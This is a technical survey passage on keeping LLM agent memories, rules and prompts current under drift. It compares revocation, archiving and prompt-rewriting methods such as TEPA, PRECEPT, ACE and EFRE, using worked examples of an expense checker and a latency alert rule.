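The operator of the expense checker can use the same reasoning to find which stored examples to review when the hotel limit rises from €150 to €200. An example with a €120 or €260 bill is still right. One with a €170 bill that went to a manager is now wrong, unless the claim also needed a manager because it lacked a receipt. If the rule is vaguer, such as "send unusual claims to a manager", a program can't calculate which examples a change affects, and someone has to judge them one by one.

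### When nobody records the change

Lamaakal's system needs two versions of a rule, and Vasilopoulos's detector needs a commit. Much drift produces neither. Fraudsters can change their methods without leaving such a record, and hotel prices can rise until ordinary rooms exceed a €150 limit. The text of the rule stays the same, so comparing versions shows no difference.

Even a deliberate change can go unrecorded. If the finance director raises the hotel limit in a meeting, the software has nothing to compare until someone writes the new limit down. The record must also be in a source the software checks. A detector that reads only a project's own commits would miss a change to an outside service the project uses.

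Records of past decisions can also be missing. When Lamaakal removed the provenance, the system had to recheck every record, and the average update took 862 seconds instead of 179. If nobody recorded the change itself, the operator has to rely on rising error counts or on a user mentioning something that conflicts with an old entry.

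## Retiring individual entries

When an operator suspects an entry is stale, the simplest repair is to stop putting it into the prompt. The system can delete the entry or revoke it, which means taking it out of use but keeping it in an archive. A person can make this choice for a dozen entries, but with thousands the software has to make it and needs a policy for doing so.

### Simple policies

The easiest policy is to keep every entry and let the model pick the right one. Under "latest value wins", a new value for a property overwrites the old one. A sliding window keeps only the most recent entries, such as the last 50. Decay lowers an entry's rank as it ages, so searches return it less often.

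Windows and decay treat old entries as stale, but old entries are often still correct. The mileage rate may be three years old and still right, while a hotel limit written last week may already be wrong. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also describes forgetting entries that the system seldom retrieves or that seem unimportant. Forgetting by retrieval count would keep an outdated hotel limit, because the system retrieves it for every hotel claim. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) recommends simple age-based or random deletion where cost matters most, and decay weighted by importance where an agent has to stay consistent across sessions, but neither policy checks whether an entry is still true.

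*FadeMem* (2026) combines decay with a check for contradictions. When a language model judges that a new entry contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old entry's strength by

exp(−ρ · min(Δ / W, 1)),

where Δ is the difference in age between the two entries, W is a fixed number of days and ρ sets how strong the effect is. Take ρ = 1 and W = 30 as an illustration. An entry that is at least 30 days older than its replacement keeps 37% of its strength, but one that is a day older keeps 97%. If a clerk records the €150 limit on Monday and the company raises it on Tuesday, the wrong entry stays almost as prominent as before. Even a heavily decayed entry remains in the store, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that the right query can still bring it back.

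*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a policy of adding records selectively and deleting some of them beat baseline policies by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies in a simulation where an agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks and a hidden setting determines which tool works. The tasks form four phases of 40. In the third phase, the reversal, the tool that used to work stops working, and in the fourth the old conditions return. The paper also tests the policies on 300 questions about numbered facts, where a later fact replaces an earlier one. The table gives each policy's success rate, including that of TEPA, the paper's own method.

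| Policy | Tool choice during the reversal | Questions about changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | – |
| Keep everything | 0.210 | 0.583 |
| Latest value wins | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Prefer recent entries | about 0.21 | 0.510 |
| Sliding window | – | 0.580 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.580 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.890 |

"Latest value wins" matched the best method on the questions because the list of facts explicitly includes every new value. In the tool simulation, it did no better than keeping everything. There the method stores only tools that worked. A stale entry can therefore block the evidence against it, as a rule can, because an agent that follows the entry keeps failing and has no success to overwrite it with.

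Overwriting also goes wrong when two sources disagree and neither is clearly newer. In a test in *MoM* (2026), two reports put the same object in different places, and a later check settled which was right. Until that check, a store that keeps only the latest value returns one report as fact and is right half the time. The tested system kept both reports, flagged the conflict whenever someone asked, and answered 97.9% of questions correctly after the check. A store that kept both reports but never recorded the check's outcome answered 57.1% correctly. The method in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also keeps both claims when their scores are too close, which leaves more cases undecided.

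### How TEPA revokes an entry

TEPA checks for explicit contradictions by storing each observation as a key (e.g. the company's hotel limit) and a value (€150), then comparing observations that share a key.

Each entry is in one of three states. A *hypothesis* is a candidate that the system does not use yet. An *active* entry can go into the prompt. A *revoked* entry stays in the archive, where ordinary searches don't reach it. A new value becomes a hypothesis after three supporting observations, and becomes active if its estimated validity is at least 0.6.

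TEPA calculates that estimate as DriftInspector does, from the number of observations that supported the entry, s, and the number that contradicted it, f:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

q is the Bayesian posterior mean. It is the share of future observations expected to agree with the entry, assuming every share was equally likely at the start. With no observations, q is 0.5.

TEPA revokes an active entry if it fails either of two tests. An entry fails the posterior test if q is below 0.3 after at least five observations. It fails the recent-outcome test if there are at least three recent observations and the share of successes among them is below 0.34.

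A hotel limit with 10 successes and no contradictions has q = 11/12, or 0.92. If the company then changes the limit and every new observation contradicts the entry, q is still 0.65 after five contradictions. It is 11/36 (0.306) after 24 and falls below the threshold only after the 25th, at 11/37 (0.297). An entry with 100 successes would need 235 contradictions. A good record delays removal, much as a long period of low error delays an alarm from the DDM drift detector.

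The recent-outcome test uses only the latest observations. With a window of three, two contradictions are enough to revoke an entry, because the share of successes is then 1/3 = 0.333. With a window of five, it takes four. The posterior test can never be the first to revoke an entry when the window is three, since q cannot fall below 0.3 without two contradictions occurring close together at some point. This is consistent with the experiments, in which moving the 0.3 threshold to 0.2 or 0.4 made little difference, whereas a longer recent window noticeably slowed adaptation.

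All of this depends on having the right keys, which fixed templates supplied in the experiments. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success in the reversal phase fell from 0.950 to 0.777, still far above the result without memory. Ordinary notes are harder to label, and notes that conflict implicitly may not share a key.

### Memory that is worse than none

During the reversal, the agent did better with an empty memory than with everything it had stored. Zhou and colleagues call this memory pollution and measure it with an index,

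(S_none − S_memory) / S_none,

where S_none and S_memory are the success rates without and with memory. For the policy of keeping everything, the index is (0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309, or about 0.32. The agent lost roughly a third of the successes it would have had with no memory. A negative index means that the memory helped.

They also derive a condition for when pollution occurs. Let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves the stale value, η the probability that the model then follows it, and b the gain in accuracy that the still-correct entries bring compared with no memory. Memory does more harm than good if

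ξη > b.

Suppose the system retrieves the old hotel limit for 90% of the claims that the change affects, and the correct entries are worth 20 percentage points. In the swap experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B followed the obsolete statement about 55% of the time and Qwen3-14B about 12%. For Qwen2.5-7B, ξη is 0.50, so the operator would do better to empty the store. For Qwen3-14B, it is 0.11, so the store is still worth having, although removing the stale entry would improve it.

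In the tool simulation, a deterministic program rather than a language model chose the tool from the active entries, so the results show what happens when an agent always acts on its memory, not how often a real model would. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real data files and software libraries, again using a deterministic program, and got nearly the same figures: 0.203 for keeping everything, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA. The design still shows that revocation caused TEPA's higher score, since TEPA scored 0.211 without that step.

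In the simulation, an "oracle" that cleared the memory at the exact moment of the change was supposed to mark the upper limit, but it scored only 0.812. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to the weak program that chooses tools when the memory is empty. If they are right, much of TEPA's success comes from quickly acquiring the replacement, not just from removing the stale entry.

A third test used changing user preferences. A variant of TEPA tested each new entry on three tasks before activating it, to check that it helped where it should and did no damage elsewhere. During the reversal, the variant scored 0.872, compared with 0.837 for a system with no memory and 0.138 for one that kept every entry. Over the whole test, the variant scored 0.910 and beat the system with no memory by only 0.002, well within the margin of error. The variant prevented the damage that stale preferences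 do, but storing no preferences worked about as well overall.

TEPA did badly on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the author of a certain book was born. Its accuracy was 0.040, compared with 0.080 for keeping everything. On a version with 262,000 tokens of single facts, it scored 0.000, compared with 0.350 for keeping everything. These tests had between 20 and 100 questions, so the first gap could be chance, but the second is too large for that. Zhou and colleagues attribute both failures to the difficulty of finding and linking facts in long texts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both methods got their text from the same search. The task is feasible, since *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports 93% on single facts and 41% on linked facts at 262,000 tokens, using GPT-4o to extract the relevant facts and a separate step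 to choose among them.

Removing entries can lower accuracy on linked questions if facts are grouped incorrectly. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, had a model group related facts from the same benchmark and kept only the newest in each group. The model often grouped facts about different relations together, so the system deleted facts that were not stale. It answered 4% of the linked questions correctly, compared with 9% when it deleted nothing. When the model handled each part of the question separately, the grouping improved, and deletion then raised the score from 14% to 28%.

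### PRECEPT's two-failure rule

*PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) uses a harsher method. It stores each rule under an exact combination of conditions, such as the codes for a closed port and an urgent shipment, together with the solution that worked. When the same combination comes up again, ordinary code looks up the rule, so no language model has to interpret it.

PRECEPT gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1. A failure halves it and a success adds 0.25, so a rule at 1 drops to 0.5 after one failure and returns to 0.75 after the next success. After two consecutive failures, PRECEPT deletes the rule without archiving it, regardless of its confidence or how often it worked before. It rebuilds the prompt from the current rules, and this also removes the deleted rule from the prompt.

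To test drift, Shahmansoori trained PRECEPT, changed the correct solution for more than 93% of the combinations, and then presented each combination four more times. In a simulated shipping task with four possible ports, PRECEPT's first attempt was right 28.3% of the time at the first of these encounters and 83.3% at the fourth. Shahmansoori presents this as a 55-point recovery.

The figure measures PRECEPT's improvement on its own low starting point, not its lead over other systems. At the first encounter PRECEPT did worse than both competitors because it applied its outdated rules so strictly. ExpeL, which stores lessons as text, rose by 41 points over the same four encounters, from 35.7% to 77.1%. The starting figure also has a large margin of uncertainty, 20.3 points either way, and the final one has 29.8, partly because only eight of the ten runs were complete at the end. The final results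 are therefore too uncertain to show whether PRECEPT or ExpeL did better, but they favour PRECEPT over the other competitor, Full Reflexion, which ended at 43.8%. On a harder task with software services, PRECEPT improved by 23.2 points and ExpeL by 22.7, though PRECEPT was well ahead throughout. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

PRECEPT also has to choose between sources when documents loaded before deployment disagree with its own recent experience. It models each source's reliability as a beta distribution, which works like a count of past successes and failures. The documents start with five of each, for an average reliability of 0.5, and recent experience starts with five successes and three failures, for an average of 0.625. When the sources conflict, PRECEPT can draw a random value from each distribution and follow the source with the higher value, so it still sometimes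 tries the less trusted source. After each conflict, the winning source gains a success and the losing source gains a failure.

Shahmansoori tested this with hostile documents that recommended a wrong but plausible option for every combination of conditions. PRECEPT's first-attempt success rate fell to 92.5% for shipping and 80.0% for software services. Both were drops of five percentage points, within the margin of error. With retries, the rates reached 100% and 81.7%, respectively. PRECEPT favored recent experience over the documents in every recorded conflict, and the documents' estimated reliability fell to between 0.01 and 0.06.

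Those estimates follow from the counting. The runs had between 73 and 472 conflicts. A source that starts with five successes and five failures and then loses 73 times has an average of 5/83, or 0.06. After 472 losses, the average is 5/482, or 0.01. Because the documents were always wrong, the test could not show whether PRECEPT would recognise a correct document, such as a new travel policy that contradicts months of experience under the old one. Each estimate also covers a whole source, so one outdated page could reduce the system's trust in the entire handbook.

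The paper's theoretical ratios are weaker evidence still. Shahmansoori calculates that PRECEPT is 64 times as resilient to drift as systems that store lessons as text. The calculation assumes that PRECEPT detects 95% of failures and the others 60%, independently each time, so the chances of missing two in a row are 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.40² = 0.16. Shahmansoori chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. The formula also doesn't match how PRECEPT deletes rules. PRECEPT must detect both failures before it deletes a rule, so a stale rule survives two uses with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the other systems, which reduces the ratio to 6.6. The paper's 22.6-fold advantage for rules with ten conditions also comes from assumed accuracies, and it concerns finding rules, not removing them.

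### Fast removal and wrongful removal

A correct rule sometimes fails by chance. A clerk may label a claim wrongly, or a service may time out. Suppose a correct rule fails in 10% of its uses, independently each time. Let E be the average number of uses before PRECEPT deletes it, and E₁ the average number still to come after a single failure. Then

E = 1 + 0.9E + 0.1E₁  and  E₁ = 1 + 0.9E,

which gives E = 110. If an operator has 200 rules like this and the system uses each of them once a day, it will delete nearly two correct rules a day.

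Waiting for more failures makes wrongful deletion much rarer but keeps stale rules in use longer. The table gives the average number of uses before removal. The middle column matches the outdated hotel limit from the discussion of drift detectors, which gave the wrong decision for 20 of 40 claims. The last row shows TEPA's recent-outcome test with a window of three, for an entry with a good record.

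| Removal after | Stale rule that always fails | Stale rule that fails half the time | Correct rule that fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in a row | 2 | 6 | 110 |
| 3 failures in a row | 3 | 14 | 1,110 |
| 4 failures in a row | 4 | 30 | 11,110 |
| 2 failures in the last 3 uses | 2 | 4.7 | 63 |

Waiting for a third failure before deleting a rule makes wrongful deletion ten times rarer. If the rule has become completely wrong, the wait adds only one mistake, so it is usually worthwhile. It is less worthwhile for a partly stale rule, which would take more than twice as long to delete. TEPA's test would remove correct entries even sooner than PRECEPT's, but TEPA archives the entries it removes. The simulations by Zhou and colleagues used deterministic programs, so they don't show how often TEPA would revoke a correct entry that had failed by chance.

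The harm from each kind of mistake matters as much as its frequency. Vinayaka measured the effect of deletion using artificial memories with correct labels, such as "current" or "superseded". With perfect labels, deleting the outdated memories raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points compared with keeping everything. With half of the labels replaced at random, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Deletion broke even when 67% to 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

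Vinayaka then introduced the two kinds of error separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5. With a 20% error rate, deletion still gained 18.0 points when the errors left stale facts in place, but only 4.7 when they removed current ones. At 40%, deletion gained 10.7 points with the first kind of error and lost 3.3 with the second. A model that sees both the old and the new hotel limit may still use the right one, but it can't if the new limit has been deleted.

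This seems to favour keeping doubtful entries, whereas the reversal test favours removing them quickly. The two cases differ in whether a replacement exists. In Vinayaka's tests, the current fact was usually present beside the stale one. In the reversal phase, the agent had only the old tool until it found a new one, so keeping the entry meant repeating the same mistake.

Marking doubtful entries in the prompt instead of deleting them did not avoid the problem. With GPT-4o-mini, marking raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were right but lowered it by 11.8 points when they were at their worst, because the wrong labels misled the model. An operator who can't tell how good the labels are could test both deleting doubtful entries and keeping everything on recent questions with known answers, then use whichever does better. When Vinayaka did this, accuracy over a range of label qualities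 was 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for always keeping.

Some systems evaluate an entry without labels, using the results that follow its use. *When to Forget* (2026) proposes a running score of how often tasks succeed after the system retrieves an entry. It notes that this score measures association, not causation. An entry that applies only to difficult claims will score low even if it is correct.

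In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) show that adding or removing an entry changes nothing if the system never retrieves it, so its estimated value is zero whether it is useless or vital. On two benchmarks of long conversations, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the entries needed to answer the questions, and choosing deletions by estimated value was no better than chance. For example, a system could easily delete a rule for the annual accounts in October, before the rule is needed. Behnam and Wang reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen entries, which raised the score for distinguishing needed entries from unneeded ones from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. They also stress that a system can still delete an entry it kept by mistake but can't recover one it deleted.

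### What an archive adds

An archive removes most of that asymmetry. If the system revokes a correct rule after two unlucky failures, someone can review the week's revocations and restore it. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for removing an entry from the prompt and a much higher one for permanently deleting it.

An archive should also help when old conditions return. Suppose the company raises its hotel limit to €200 for each year's trade fair season and then goes back to €150. PRECEPT would have to relearn the old limit by trial and error, while an archive would still have the entry, its exceptions and the examples that depend on it. Zhou and colleagues show one entry that TEPA activates, revokes and later reactivates.

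The results don't show that the archive made the return faster, and the averages suggest that the change back hurt TEPA's performance. TEPA led the policy of keeping everything by 74.0 points during the reversal but by only 16.7 points over all four phases. Because the phases were equally long, TEPA must have been about 2.4 points behind on average in the other three. The return phase may account for much of this, because the old entry was right again and the policy of keeping everything had never stopped using it, while TEPA had to collect new evidence first.

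Software can also miss that a value has changed back. Vinayaka tried a simple program that ordered memories by date and skipped exact repeats. If a value changed from A to B and back to A, the program treated the last statement as a copy of the first and kept B as the current value. The memory package Mem0 answered only 23.5% of questions about values that had changed back, compared with 48.0% of all questions. The system therefore has to record the restoration as a separate event and give the restored entry a new date.

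Archived entries are also the only source for answering questions about the past. If an auditor asks which hotel limit applied in March, the correct answer is the old limit. Wang and colleagues included 100 such questions in their tests of PACMI. It answered all of them correctly when its superseded entries were preserved, but only 36% without them. A system that rewrote its memories in place answered 42% correctly.

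Ordinary searches have to exclude the archive, or stale entries will end up back in the prompt. The archive also shouldn't hold anything a person has asked the operator to erase. Revoking an entry does not satisfy such a request, and deleting it may not either. *Always-On Agents* warns that a summary written before the deletion can still contain the fact, so the operator has to find and erase the copies too.

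## Rewriting rules and prompts from new data

Deleting an outdated hotel limit from the prompt leaves the expense checker with no limit. If the company has announced a new one, a clerk can type it in. But fraudsters don't announce changes in their methods, so a replacement fraud rule has to come from recent cases. The editor, the language model call that rewrites a rule or prompt, then needs evidence of current conditions, and the operator needs a way to check that the new text is better than the old.

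### Repairing a set of rules

An early method, LLM-DA, predicts political events from a database of dated facts about who did what to whom. Under one of its rules, for example, a government that has held talks with another might later sign an agreement with it. In *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) sample chains of events from older data, and GPT-3.5 turns these into general rules. They then use more recent data to measure each rule's confidence, which is the share of cases meeting its conditions in which its prediction came true. GPT-3.5 rewrites rules with a confidence below 0.01, using rules sampled from the recent data as the standard. The process runs five times.

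The predictions are ranked lists, scored from 0 to 1. A list scores 1 if the correct answer comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and the scores are averaged. On events from 2014, rules from the older data scored 0.450. Adding the recent data without rewriting any rules raised this to 0.457, and rewriting raised it to 0.471. On a dataset covering 2005 to 2015, the corresponding scores were 0.503, 0.511 and 0.521. Rewriting helped more than recent data alone, but both gains are small. A second model that uses no rules contributes to all these scores, and alone it scores 0.441 on the 2014 events and 0.495 on the 2005 to 2015 dataset.

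The threshold of 0.01 selects only rules that almost never work. A rule that used to be right nine times in ten and is now right three times in ten has a confidence of 0.3, so it is not sent to the editor. An operator would do better to compare each rule with its earlier record.

An editor that sees only current failures can easily break cases that used to work. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, give their editor more information. Their rules form a short Python function that classifies patients, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes and revises it. In each round, the editor receives:

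- every earlier version of the function, with the reasons for each change
- a sample of the training cases that the current version gets wrong
- a sample of the cases that the last change broke, meaning that the previous version got them right and the current one doesn't
- a description of the task and of which accuracy measures matter most

The editor may make only small changes to thresholds, weights or conditions. The software keeps any version that passes its basic code checks, even if it performs worse, because a later edit may build on it. At the end, the software selects the version that does best on separate validation cases. The editor never sees the validation results, so it can't tailor the function to them. In one run, the first version found about 95% of the positive cases but correctly cleared only about 15% of the negative ones. After nine revisions, the function was much better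 balanced.

When the available columns change, the editor starts from the old function, the names of the dropped and added columns, and fresh statistics for the added ones. The statistics for all other columns carry over from the first stage. This is a weakness, because typical values can drift in a column that keeps its name. The editor would then have outdated statistics, and the function's mistakes would be its only evidence of the change.

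To simulate drift, Xu and colleagues used a real change in how doctors assess sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The older criteria, SIRS, are based on signs of inflammation, while the newer SOFA score measures organ failure. They trained the function on 1,000 intensive-care records that included SIRS, then replaced SIRS with SOFA and supplied only 40 new records. The revised function reached an F1 of 0.685, the highest of the seven methods tested. A function written from scratch using the same 40 records reached 0.665.

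This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported accuracies imply that half of the test cases were positive, and calling every patient positive would then give an F1 of 0.667. Starting from the old function raised the share of positive cases found from 81.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of negative cases correctly identified from 37.0% to 28.7%. In a test set of 800, that is about 32 more correct detections and 33 more false alarms. Accuracy was 58.9% with the old function and 59.1% without it. The editor kept the function running after a column disappeared, but the inherited rules did not make it better at distinguishing positive patients from negative ones.

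### Playbooks and context collapse

An operator who asks a model to "update the playbook" because one entry is stale also risks losing good entries. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe this failure, which they call context collapse, in a system where a model rewrote the entire store of advice at every step. At step 60, the store contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model achieved with no stored advice.

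Their own method, ACE, never has a model rewrite the whole playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text and two counters, which record how often the entry helped and how often it did harm. An update works as follows:

1. The *generator* attempts a task using the playbook and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The *reflector* examines the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons from them, refining these over as many as five rounds.
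3. The *curator* turns the lessons into a few itemised edits.
4. Ordinary code merges the edits into the playbook and leaves the other entries alone. From time to time, it also removes entries that are very similar in meaning.

In tests, ACE used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct answers for the training tasks. Without those answers, ACE still reached 57.2%, because the reflector received feedback on whether the agent's code had worked. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a whole prompt and tests the candidates, reached 46.4%. On two financial benchmarks, ACE with correct answers raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%.

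ACE depends on the quality of its lessons. On one of the financial benchmarks, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it updated the playbook during the test without access to the correct answers. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when the researchers told the reflector to produce harmful lessons at every step, but was 76.1% when they did so at only one step in five.

None of these tests involved drift. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the tasks for the runs in which ACE learned during the test, so early and late tasks came from the same distribution and no lesson could become outdated. They suggest that experts could remove outdated entries, but leave this to future work.

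ACE's step for removing duplicates could mishandle facts that change. "The hotel limit is €150" and "the hotel limit is €200" are so similar in meaning that the step might treat the correction as a duplicate. If it keeps both, the model has to choose between them. The curator should therefore replace the old entry by its identifier instead of adding the new limit as another lesson.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes a more suitable test. Agents train on blocks of 50 tasks, and the topic, domain or required workflow changes from one block to the next. After each block, the researchers freeze the agent's stored knowledge and test the agent on new tasks of every kind in the sequence to see what it has learned and what it has lost. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures such losses separately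 for each type of user request, so that a gain on one type can't hide a loss on another.

### Edits that damage what worked before

Interference occurs when an edit that helps with current cases makes the system worse at others. Suppose that, after the slowdown in one region of the website, an editor receives a batch of false alarms from there and raises the cutoff for all regions from 200 to 260 ms. False alarms in the slow region fall from 21% to 0.07%, and the improvement holds on further requests from that region. But in every other region, the share of faults that the rule catches falls from 79% to about 5%.

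A common acceptance rule would let this edit through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, write it as two conditions. If R is the score, S the current prompt and S′ the proposed one, the system accepts S′ when

R(S′; current batch) > R(S; current batch)  and

R(S′; current validation data) > R(S; current validation data).

The validation data guard against a prompt that fits only the few cases in the batch. But they come from the same task as the batch, so neither condition detects worse performance on earlier tasks.

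To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues had several methods learn three tasks in turn with Qwen3-8B: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering biology questions. GEPA raised the score on the financial questions from 22.8% to 53.2%, but lost most of that gain after the biology stage, when the score fell to 28.1%. ACE lost 9.4 points on the same questions, so its itemised edits seem to have limited the damage without preventing it. Interference also affects methods that update weights. A reinforcement learning method lost 16.5 points on tool use during the biology stage.

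In the paper's example, a prompt optimised by GEPA includes advice to look at the last table first and to prefer whole-number answers if recent examples all required them. These rules are based on chance features of the training cases and could become wrong as soon as the layout of the reports changes.

The proposed remedy, EFRE, adds a third condition. Each prompt has a history of up to 20 recent examples that it learned from, and a revision must keep at least 90% of the old prompt's score on them:

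R(S′; history) ≥ (1 − ε) R(S; history), with ε = 0.1.

If a revision helps with the current task but fails this check, EFRE discards it and tries revising each of its other prompts, testing each revision against that prompt's own history. If none passes, it writes a new prompt, up to 50. When a question arrives, a language model chooses which prompt to use.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the editor, EFRE lost only 1.6 points on the financial questions during the biology stage. Its final average over the three tasks was 63.1%, compared with 42.1% for ACE and 40.6% for GEPA.

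The history check explains only a small part of EFRE's lead over GEPA. During the biology stage, GEPA lost an average of 11.8 points on the two earlier tasks, while EFRE lost 0.3. Liu and colleagues then ran EFRE with ε = 1, which lets every revision pass the history check, so the system never needs a second prompt. That version lost only 2.6 points. The rest of EFRE's lead may come from how the editor words its revisions. The strictest setting, ε = 0, did worse than no check, losing 3.8 points and gaining less on the new task. With only 20 examples, this setting can block a good edit because of one chance error.

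Liu and colleagues point out that small losses can accumulate, because the check compares each revision only with the version before it. Seven edits that each lowered the score by the full 10% allowed would leave 48% of the original score (0.9⁷). An operator could prevent this by also comparing each revision with a fixed earlier version.

Drift creates a more serious problem for this check, because the stored examples can become outdated. In the three-task experiment, the correct answers to old questions never changed. Suppose the hotel limit rises to €200, and 4 of the 20 stored examples are bills between €150 and €200 labelled "needs approval". If the old prompt matches all 20 labels, a correct revision matches only 16, or 80%, and fails the check. EFRE might then write a second prompt with the new limit and keep the first, which would leave the selector to choose between two hotel limits.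 The operator has to relabel or remove the affected examples before running the check. Comparing the old and new versions of the rule, as Lamaakal's system does, would identify them.

### Separate playbooks for separate parts of the stream

Another way to limit interference is to store unrelated lessons separately from the start. *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into branches. For each request, a language model writes a two-part label for the kind of work and the subject, such as completing code that uses a particular library. RIZZ uses the branch with the same or a very similar label if there is one, and normally starts a new branch if there isn't. Each branch stores successful examples, mistakes and if-then rules with counts of how often they helped or did harm. An automatic check scores every answer, and only answers that score well enough become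 stored examples.

New lessons go into one branch, but RIZZ can also retrieve examples and rules from other branches. Only stored mistakes stay within their own branch, because a warning that is right for one kind of task may be wrong for another.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, RIZZ beat the same model without memory on all four benchmarks tested. It raised the score from 0.637 to 0.706 on TRACE, a sequence of different language tasks, and from 0.202 to 0.484 on questions about long past conversations. ACE scored only 0.047 on TRACE because its playbook outgrew the 200,000 tokens the model can read at once. Small edits prevent a sudden collapse, but the playbook keeps growing unless it is pruned. ACE's design allows pruning when the playbook gets too long, so a different setup might have avoided the failure. On customer service tasks, where the playbook caused no such failure, ACE scored 0.370 and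 RIZZ 0.400.

On 1,000 TRACE examples with GPT-4o-mini, most of the benefit came from including verified memories in the prompt, and separating them into branches added a modest amount. The full system scored 0.505, compared with 0.485 when everything went into one branch and 0.439 when the prompt contained no verified memories.

Splitting the stream too finely can also hurt performance. On one set of programming questions, RIZZ spread the requests over about forty branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and did worse than the model without memory. Merging the branches by programming library did not help. Goel and colleagues did not test what happens when the correct answers within a branch change. Separate branches would keep such a change from spreading, but someone would still have to revise the stale rules in each affected branch.

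### Three ways to rewrite the latency rule

After the slowdown in one region, which has 10% of the traffic, the website's team could repair its latency rule in any of three ways. As before, healthy requests average 180 ms in that region and 120 ms elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 25 ms, and a fault adds 100 ms.

Two of the rewrites use the cutoffs considered earlier. One sets 242 ms for everyone, and the other sets 260 ms for the slow region and 200 ms elsewhere. The third has no fixed cutoff and flags any request more than 80 ms above its region's average over the past 24 hours. At first, it flags the same requests as the regional cutoffs.

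A second drift then occurs when the company extends the security check to all the other regions, and healthy requests there also slow to 180 ms. The table shows how each rewrite performs in those regions before and after the change.

| Rewritten rule | False alarms before | Faults caught before | False alarms after | Faults caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 242 ms | under 0.0001% | 19% | 0.7% | 94% |
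| 260 ms in the slow region, 200 ms elsewhere | 0.07% | 79% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 80 ms above the region's recent average | 0.07% | 79% | 0.07% | 79% |

Only the relative rule still works after the second drift without being revised. With a million healthy requests a day across the whole site, it produces about 700 false alarms, compared with 6,600 for the single cutoff and 191,000 for the regional cutoffs. The single cutoff does better than the regional ones only because it was already much too high for the other regions. If the slow region instead got faster servers and its average fell to 80 ms, both the single and regional cutoffs would miss more than 99% of the faults there, while the relative rule would still catch 79%.

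The relative rule needs time to adjust. Just after the change, its cutoff is still about 200 ms, so it flags 21% of healthy requests. Twelve hours later, assuming steady traffic, half of the data in the window comes from after the change, so the cutoff is 230 ms and the rule flags 2.3% of healthy requests. With a shorter window, the rule would adjust faster, but it would also adjust faster to a slowdown that is itself a fault.

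Calculating averages separately by region also matters. An average and standard deviation calculated over all regions together after the first drift would give a cutoff of about 225 ms. With that cutoff, the rule would flag 3.7% of healthy requests in the slow region and catch only 43% of faults elsewhere.

Even this version contains a number that can become outdated: the 80 ms margin, which is 3.2 times the original standard deviation. If response times become more variable and the standard deviation doubles to 50 ms, the rule flags 5.5% of healthy requests even though the average hasn't changed. The team could also recalculate the standard deviation from recent data, but the rule would then allow even slower responses.

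Like the relative rule from Argos, this rule can miss a slowdown that is a real fault. The team can guard against this with a second rule that raises an alarm whenever a region's average exceeds a fixed limit, such as the longest delay that customers will tolerate. That limit depends on the customers, so a new security check or a faster server does not make it stale.

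## Deciding when to revise under noisy or hostile feedback

An employee complains that the expense checker should not have sent a €170 hotel bill to a manager. The company may have raised its limit, or the employee may simply dislike the existing one. If the editor rewrites the rule after every complaint, a false report can become a lasting mistake, but waiting for more evidence lets a stale rule keep producing wrong decisions.

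How long to wait depends on how often rules change and how often feedback is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the limit has changed. Reviewers reject 10% of correct decisions, and after a change they would reject half of the checker's decisions on hotel bills. By Bayes' theorem, one rejection raises the probability of a change to 5%. Two in a row raise it to 20%, three to 56% and four to 86%.

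### Three gates for the editor

*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) tests three rules, called gates, for when to call the editor. The gates draw on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers use to keep machines on target by reacting to the current error, its accumulation and its rate of change. Let eₜ be 1 if the feedback at step t marks the answer as wrong, and 0 otherwise.

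The *proportional gate* calls the editor whenever eₜ = 1.

The *integral gate* keeps a running total in which older errors fade,

Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

It calls the editor when A reaches a threshold, then resets A to zero.

The *derivative gate* uses the same total but saves the old prompt before each edit. It leaves the new prompt alone for five cases and then restores the old one if

ē_post − ē_pre ≥ 0.15,

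where ē_pre and ē_post are the average errors over the five cases before and after the edit.

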